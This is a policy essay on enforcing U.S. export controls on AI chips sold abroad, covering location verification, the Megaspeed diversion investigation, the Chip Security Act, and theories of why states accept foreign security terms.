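Officials can check compliance remotely by comparing licences, customs filings and warehouse receipts. This catches mistakes and careless evasion and requires almost nothing from the host government, but it is much less effective against forged papers and later resales. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, distributors and small resellers. Under American rules, it is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it had "knowledge" of the reseller's plan, but it must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them.

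Usage records from data centres are more informative. A cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer did by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they reached. BIS needs something like this to enforce its limit of 12 million TPP on computing power for companies from China and other D:5 countries. One data centre's records won't show that a customer also rents chips elsewhere, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

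Such reporting requires the host to give up confidentiality. That matters in Malaysia, where people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia's own rule limits Chinese customers to 49 percent of a cloud partner's services. At a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that would allow 4,900 to serve Chinese companies, more than six times the new BIS threshold.

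Customer screening is meant to catch a banned company buying under another name, but searching for names can reveal little, as the case of Megaspeed shows. American authorities are investigating this Singaporean cloud company. HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* reports that Megaspeed's sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, which was founded in October 2023 and has the same two listed officers. Megaspeed's accounts were more revealing, with assets growing from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. That growth doesn't prove anything illegal, but a seller should have asked where the money came from.

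Sellers do most of their screening before a sale, so they can miss a later change of owner or customer. Honest buyers bear much of the burden. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, as saying that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

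### Locating a chip by its signal delay

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a random challenge. The chip sends back an answer that requires its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms in each direction, so the chip's distance $d$ from the server is

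$$d \le 200 \times \frac{10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

The chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the delay, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Further delay makes the result less useful but can't make a distant chip look near. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 km. If several landmark servers are used, the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

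Checking a chip's location by how quickly it responds to a server should work well in Malaysia. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen could not respond to a Singaporean server over fibre in less than about 26 ms, while one in Johor, just across the strait, should need only a few. Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a response within about 1.4 ms to rule China out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests additional network-based checks for chips close to a border.

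The method can't find a chip that is in a crate or switched off. It also can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that is legally in Malaysia. Of the checks made inside the building, it is the least intrusive for the host country, although a foreign company or government would regularly receive data about local machines. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very small compared with Nvidia's sales.

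Public evidence that location verification works comes from small tests. Researchers have demonstrated a version on H100 chips, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as successful and Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. American trade associations want the technology validated at "a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirement, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test the technology at that scale without deploying it. That is a fair objection to demanding complete proof, but a trial in a few countries could still come first.

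If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place. To address this risk, Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to recognise chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and had the processing units on each chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which the units finished differed from chip to chip, so they used it as a fingerprint. Over 480 runs, they matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and made no errors when they took the better of two fingerprints.

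The result is promising for identifying chips, but locating them remains a problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 0.1% in running time would create an uncertainty of 2.9 ms, or about 290 km of distance. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after a chip has travelled or changed temperature, and their sample was only 24 chips, while recent deals involve hundreds of thousands.

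### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large numbers of its chips. The software can check which country a chip is in, and the company says it has no "kill switch" to turn chips off remotely. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who trained as a physicist and co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives being far more confident in private that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

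On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, only a third of the number Qatar alone may receive by the end of 2028. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the software's cryptographic identity check works on Blackwell and newer chips but not on the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Many of the chips whose whereabouts are now in dispute belong to that older generation.

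Congress may soon require some form of checking through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and passed unanimously by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act. The defence bill was not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

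The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The March version allowed either location checks or periodic audits, so its text is looser than the common description of it as a tracking law. The blogger Laiba Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a data centre could prepare for a "periodic" audit but not for a random one. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in the detailed rules.

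The Senate has passed a bill to pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed to pass the House. An employee may notice a fake customer or an empty rack that no landmark server could detect.

### What the Megaspeed investigation has established

Megaspeed is alleged to have helped Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips they could not legally buy, either by sending the chips to China or by renting out computing power outside China. Sending the chips without a licence was plainly illegal, but the law on renting was much less clear before November 2026. Megaspeed denies breaking American rules.

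Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is about ten times the annual budget requested for BIS. This import figure does not show that any of the hardware went to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed together and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports that the two departments disclosed no charges when they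 described the case in November 2026.

Neither government has published what the inspectors counted or concluded in June 2025. A count could have shown whether chips were missing from the site, but inspectors visiting with Singaporean police could not check the machines that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had imported into Malaysia. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to make a full inventory. Megaspeed did not say how many chips it owned or whether BIS had found violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

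In February 2025, Singapore had opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that investigators had released Alice Huang because there was "no basis for further prosecution". Singapore is still investigating the company and has not charged it. In a separate case over purchases of 917 servers, Singapore has charged five people and six companies. This suggests that its own laws can apply to this trade, though no court has tested those charges yet.

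On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the site visit, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that it did not state that diversion had occurred. The listing came after Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had become a political scandal in Washington, and senators from both parties criticised the delay. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce had handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. The department says it followed proper procedure.

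The governments appear to have shared little information. Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in its 2025 inquiry, even though the two countries had inspected the site together. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because no foreign authority had sent credible evidence or a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had left the country, and denied that it had cleared the company. American investigators may have had good reasons to protect a criminal case, but Malaysia, the only government that could have searched its customs records, was apparently waiting for a request from the United States.

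The uncertainty has hurt Malaysian business. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value within days as investors worried about its dealings with Megaspeed. One banker said that once the United States opens a probe, "no lender will touch you". A quick, published finding would have spared companies that had done nothing wrong these losses.

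### How many chips are diverted

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has a count, and the estimate extrapolates from scattered evidence, including reported cases. It is also two years old, and enforcement and Chinese demand have both changed since.

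Criminal cases and press investigations give only a rough minimum for the scale of chip smuggling. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $800 million would buy around 30,000 chips, or fewer once server costs are included. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. These figures leave out undetected networks, depend partly on allegations, and may overlap.

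Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad stay where they are, so they should be counted separately from smuggled chips. A government that combines the two will overestimate smuggling and may choose the wrong remedy, since tracking a chip's location does not control who rents it.

### Who should do the checking

BIS inspectors have the most authority because BIS can refuse the next shipment. But BIS has few resources and answers to an administration that also wants to sell chips. Nvidia knows its products best and can access them through software, but it loses any customer it reports. It stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records.

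Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, much as the supercomputer site plans of the 1990s used independent consultants. No accreditation system exists yet. If the data centre chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS or the host government should probably choose instead.

The host government can search customs records and enter buildings without violating another country's sovereignty. But it may not want to find violations, especially when Chinese customers fill half of its data centres. Joint visits like the one in Singapore reduce that problem if both governments see the results.

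Some researchers want an international body modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that produce advanced chips, with an audited register of where the chips go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register, which would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, with nuclear inspectors' accounts of uranium and plutonium. The comparison works well for counting chips, because so few factories make the most advanced ones that a register could start there. A register would still miss chips made outside the system, just as nuclear inspectors who visited Iraq's declared sites missed its secret weapons programme.

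The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for customer screening. Nuclear inspectors check promises that a state has made about its own material, and China belongs to the IAEA. A chip inspectorate that included China could hardly enforce a rule against serving Chinese companies, and one that excluded China would look like an extension of BIS. An international body could more plausibly verify how many chips a site holds, where they are and how well the owner guards them, and leave the supplier and the host to decide who may rent them.

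## Why states adopt another state's security terms

Inspectors can check only the duties that a government has accepted. Political scientists explain in several ways why governments accept duties that another state wrote. Each explanation predicts different patterns in who signs, when they sign, and whether they keep the terms after the pressure ends.

### Pressure from a supplier

Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest home markets set the world's rules because other countries need access to those markets. If the great powers agree on a rule, it spreads and they enforce it, but if they disagree, each recruits followers for its own version. If this holds for chips, American terms will spread only where Chinese suppliers cannot offer a real alternative.

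Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), adds that friends give in to economic pressure more readily than rivals do. A rival expects more conflicts and fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next one. The chip cases fit this well. G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips, while Beijing held back chips that Washington had already approved.

Pressure can also work without a threat. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber describes how some states go ahead with an arrangement on their own, which removes other states' option of keeping the status quo. Outsiders then join because staying out has become worse, even if they would have preferred no arrangement at all. Gruber's examples include Mexico, which sought a trade deal with the United States after Canada signed one. Antwerp was in a similar position once Rotterdam admitted American customs officers.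 If Gruber is right, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that governments like the terms.

### Competition for the same investment

Governments may also sign because their competitors have. The best-known test of this idea concerns bilateral investment treaties, in which a country promises to treat foreign investors fairly and lets them take disputes to international arbitration. Developing countries had attacked similar principles at the United Nations in the 1960s and 1970s, yet by the 1990s governments were signing more than a hundred of these treaties a year.

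*Competing for Capital* (Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, 2006) explains the contradiction as a collective action problem. Poorer countries might have done better if they had all refused to sign investment treaties, but each could hope to attract investors by signing first. Caribbean governments wrote joint guidelines for resisting investors' demands, but Jamaica then signed a series of treaties that broke them.

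To test the idea, they modelled how long about 6,800 pairs of countries, each with a likely source of investment and a likely host, went without a treaty between 1958 and 2000. The main variable was the average number of treaties that the host's competitors had in force, with closer competitors counting for more. They measured closeness in three ways: by export markets, by export products, and by workforce and infrastructure.

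One more treaty in that average raised the rate of signing by 5, 11 or 4 percent, depending on the measure. The 11 percent effect is for countries that exported similar products. Because the effects compound, five more treaties in those countries' average would raise the rate by about 69 percent (1.11<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.69). By the late 1990s, a country whose product competitors averaged 15 treaties was almost 20 percentage points more likely to have signed than one whose competitors had none.

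A country that exported only fuel, ores and metals signed investment treaties at a rate 27 percent lower than one that exported none. If investors' governments had driven the treaties, resource exporters should have signed more of them, because a mining company cannot move its mine and so has the greatest need for legal protection. The lower rate fits an explanation based on competition among host countries, which have to compete for factories because manufacturers can build them almost anywhere.

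Pressure also mattered. Countries drawing on credit from the International Monetary Fund signed treaties about 40 percent faster, though the loans' own conditions may simply have made the treaties easier to accept. A shared religion, language or colonial past with other signatories made no clear difference, which is evidence against simple imitation as the explanation. Unexpectedly, countries with a better reputation for law and order signed more treaties, although they should have needed them less.

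The main methodological objection is that the study added up competitors' treaties regardless of which countries they were with. A government seeking German investment should worry much more about a competitor's treaty with Germany than about one with Sweden. Other researchers modelled each pair of countries separately and found that competitors' treaties mattered when they were with the same capital exporter.

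This correction makes the finding more relevant to chips, because buyers are competing for supply from one country. Data centres also resemble factories more than mines, since a cloud company can often choose which of several countries to build in. Competition can also lead states to accept stricter terms. Neumayer, Nunnenkamp and Roy (2014) argue in *Are Stricter Investment Rules Contagious?* that developing countries accepted stricter investment rules to stop competitors from drawing investment away. Gulf governments could likewise compete to accept tighter security terms, but only if Washington visibly rewarded them with chips for doing so.

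### Learning and persuasion

Governments may instead copy a policy because they have seen it work. Elkins and colleagues estimated how strong the link between treaties and investment would have looked to an observer in each year. Through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, the treaties appeared to bring no extra investment. By 1990, each treaty was associated with extra investment worth about 0.05 percent of a country's output. Countries signed treaties faster in years when the link looked stronger.

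This kind of learning requires results that outsiders can see. A finance ministry could look up how much foreign investment Chile had received, but no ministry can check whether customer screening at a Gulf data centre has stopped any diversion. It can see only who got chips, and may conclude that investment pledges or military help are what secure them.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how persuasion can turn a rule into a habit. Committed advocates first win over a critical mass of states. Others then follow to gain standing or avoid looking out of place, and eventually people stop debating the rule. Their main example is women's suffrage, which 20 states adopted between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930. About 48 more followed in the next two decades. Before 1930, no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards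 countries acted without such pressure.

The nuclear Additional Protocol has come fairly close to that last stage. Chip conditions are at a much earlier stage, and their chief advocate also sells the chips. It would help if the United States asked its own data centres to meet the same conditions. When it asked Japan to restrict access to supercomputers, it did not ask the same of its own facilities.

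### Do enforceable terms change conduct?

A state may sign a term and not obey it. Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) compared trade agreements with "hard" human rights terms, which let a partner withhold trade benefits after a violation, to agreements with "soft" terms, which only mention human rights. The study covered 177 states from 1972 to 2002. It rated government repression on a five-point scale, based mainly on Amnesty International's annual reports, and controlled for earlier repression, democracy, income and trade.

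States under hard terms became only slightly less repressive. A government at level 4, the second worst, had about a 51 percent chance of improving the next year under hard terms, compared with 44 percent without them. Ordinary human rights treaties and soft terms had no clear effect.

The evidence that hard terms reduce repression is stronger than the evidence that they work better than soft terms. In the main model, the two estimated effects were about the same size (−0.26 for hard terms and −0.27 for soft), but the soft estimate was less precise, partly because fewer states had soft terms. The soft estimate was smaller with two other measures of repression.

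Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, make the more basic objection that a government planning to torture prisoners has little reason to sign an agreement that punishes torture, so hard terms may appear mostly in agreements with governments that don't need them. They assembled new data on 249 agreements and 174 countries and at first found much the same effect as Hafner-Burton. They then matched each of 1,377 country-years under hard terms with a similar one without them, and the effect disappeared.

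This is a serious challenge, but it has problems. They matched countries on trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties, but not on earlier repression. They also illustrate their argument with a contrast between the European Union's agreement with Chile, which had hard terms, and its agreement with Egypt, which they say did not mention human rights. But the Egyptian agreement is one of the Euro-Mediterranean agreements that Hafner-Burton classes as hard, and its second article makes respect for human rights an essential element.

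The same doubt applies to security terms. The United Arab Emirates had offered to give up uranium enrichment before signing the nuclear agreement that banned it. Singapore's own laws already punish false declarations. If a supplier reaches agreements only with governments already willing to comply, compliance will be excellent, but the agreements may have changed very little.

### Chokepoints and ways around them

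Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a supplier's power comes from legal authority over the hubs of global networks. These networks tend to grow hubs because each new user gains by connecting where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. After 2001 the US Treasury used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

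American chip design is a hub of this kind. Export licensing lets the US government block shipments and see where chips are going, whereas Malaysia's government had to ask who was importing them.

Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to build alternatives. A country may tolerate dependence while the supplier behaves predictably, but each cut-off makes a replacement look more worthwhile. The replacement may still fail. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran outside the dollar system. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. India did better with its PARAM supercomputer, and China's chip industry has far more money and a large home market.

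A supplier that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to use it quickly, but doing so makes it fade faster. The supplier also has a reason to turn its terms into shared rules while buyers still have few alternatives, because buyers who comply only for lack of an alternative will stop once they find one.

### Credibility on both sides

A buyer has to believe that it will receive chips if it complies, and that the next US administration will keep supplying them. Investment treaties handle a similar problem by making promises expensive to break. Elkins and colleagues point out that the treaties are precisely worded, that the investor's government is a party, and that an investor can start arbitration without that government's help. Tribunals have ordered the Czech Republic to pay $350 million and Lebanon $266 million. None of the published chip terms gives a buyer similar recourse if the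 US government changes its policy.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows the risk of working to meet another state's terms before they are settled. On 8 May 2025, a week before companies had to comply, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the new administration intended to repeal the rule but had reportedly not made a final decision. A government that had spent that spring drafting assurances in return for a higher cap would have wasted its effort.

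The buyer must also believe that Washington will cut off its supply if it cheats. Spilker and Böhmelt point out that an enforcer loses trade if it punishes a violation and damages its reputation if it doesn't. The American government faces this dilemma whenever a chip buyer has also promised to invest heavily in the United States. Hafner-Burton adds that each failure to enforce weakens later threats, and that Washington has routinely dismissed or postponed complaints about labour rights under one of its trade preference schemes. However, a threat may still be credible even if Washington never cuts off supply, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out.

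These two kinds of credibility can conflict. If an administration can stop shipments at will, buyers will fear its enforcement but can't rely on it for supply. They need to expect that it will cut them off only if they violate the terms, and that it will do so if they do.

### A worked choice between two suppliers

Suppose a government is planning a data centre that will need chips for four years. The numbers here are invented. American chips would be worth 100 to it if supply continued, and meeting the security conditions would cost 15. A rival's weaker chips would be worth 60 and carry no conditions. If Washington changes its terms partway and deliveries stop, the government gets only 20 from its unfinished project. If $p$ is the chance of that happening, the American offer is worth

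$$100(1-p) + 20p - 15 = 85 - 80p$$

which is more than 60 as long as $p$ is below about 31 percent. Over four years, that is a chance of about 9 percent a year.

| Chance that US terms change | Value of the American offer | Most the buyer would pay in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 | 40 |
| 10% | 77 | 32 |
| 30% | 61 | 16 |
| 40% | 53 | 8 |
| 50% | 45 | 0 |

The last column shows why reliability also matters to the supplier. If the risk falls from 40 to 10 percent, the buyer will accept conditions four times as burdensome. Washington could therefore get stricter security by making its promises more dependable, without offering more chips.

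The better the rival's chips, the less risk from Washington the buyer will tolerate. If the weaker chips were worth 75, the buyer would switch once that risk passed 12.5 percent, or about 3 percent a year. Doubts about the rival's ability to deliver have the opposite effect. If the buyer had only a 70 percent chance of getting the weaker chips, and would otherwise get nothing, their expected value would fall from 60 to 42, and the buyer would tolerate a 54 percent risk. Huawei has exported few chips so far, which suggests that many buyers are closer to the case where delivery is uncertain.

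The risk also affects whether the buyer keeps its word. Suppose it has its first chips and could save 15 by dropping the conditions. The next American order is worth 40 more than the rival's, but will arrive only with probability $1-p$ even if the buyer behaves. If $c$ is the chance that Washington catches the violation and cuts supply, complying pays when

$$c \times (1-p) \times 40 > 15$$

$c$ has to exceed about 42 percent when $p$ is 10 percent, and about 63 percent when $p$ is 40 percent. A less reliable supplier therefore needs better inspectors, because its buyers have less to lose.

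### Security terms in export contracts

The least formal proposals would put standard terms into American sales. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends baseline security guardrails for export packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of AI computing power. To address sovereignty concerns, it suggests placing the infrastructure in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. A government could then host an American-run system with less fear that the operator would read its data, though it would still depend on the operator to keep the system running.

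The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also wants partnerships with safeguards, and would help countries get useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. It recommends measures to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. As with the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, buyers have little reason to welcome that limit.

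Contracts are quick to write and easy to adapt, but they do little to lower the risk in the worked example because a new administration can still change the export rules that the contracts depend on.

### A chip version of section 123

Congress could require an agreement with the buyer's government before any large chip export, as section 123 does for reactors. A chip statute on this model would list minimum duties and the violations that stop supply. Under such a law, BIS could not have exempted G42 from licensing by regulation alone if the exemption had removed one of those duties.

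One objection is that congressional review would be too slow, since Congress takes months to review a nuclear agreement and Nvidia releases new chips almost every year. The statute could address this by specifying the duties and letting BIS set the performance thresholds, so that the thresholds would not go out of date as those for supercomputers did.

Presidents would also want exceptions for important partners, as they did for India. A statute cannot prevent such exceptions, because Congress can always amend it, but it can force a public vote on them, so other buyers would at least know what they were.

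A more serious weakness is that an agreement modelled on section 123 would keep the conditions stable but leave the buyer's supply uncertain. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by requiring notice before new restrictions apply and protecting orders that BIS has already licensed. A right to compensation would protect buyers more, but the US government is unlikely to let an outside tribunal judge its national security decisions.

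### Chips for Peace

The most developed treaty-style proposal is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI. It proposes that the United States and its allies offer other states a package of three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and data centres.

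An international organisation would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and governments would review one another. The group could begin as a new version of CoCom, with procedures to restrain its most powerful members.

This differs from the chip deals in two ways that should make adoption easier. The United States would accept duties of its own, including safety rules for American AI companies. Members would also get something in return without having to bargain for it separately.

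One of O'Keefe's objections to the plan is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them sacrifices more benefits. The proposed answer is to apply the rules only to models with dangerous capabilities, and to find their developers by monitoring the largest users of computing power. Most other AI work would face few constraints.

Sharing benefits could also backfire if a state took chips or model weights and then left. O'Keefe wants benefits that are useful to members but hard to misuse after they leave. Subsidised access to a model run elsewhere would meet both conditions, since the provider can end it. But it would also make the recipient more dependent on the provider, which many governments hope to avoid by building their own data centres.

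How the group would restrain its strongest members is less clear. It could easily expel Kenya, but it would lose its main source of chips if it expelled the United States. The plan works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them honestly. But governments may go easy on their leading companies, or build powerful systems themselves for national security.

The political outlook has also worsened since 2024, and President Trump's opposition to global AI regulation seems to rule out such an organisation for now. Parts of the plan could still start among a few chip-producing states, just as the nuclear suppliers' rules started among a few nuclear suppliers.

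China is the hardest case. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. Admitting China would make expulsion a stronger threat, because an expelled state could no longer turn to Chinese suppliers. But the members would then have to agree on duties that apply equally to data centres in Texas and Guizhou.
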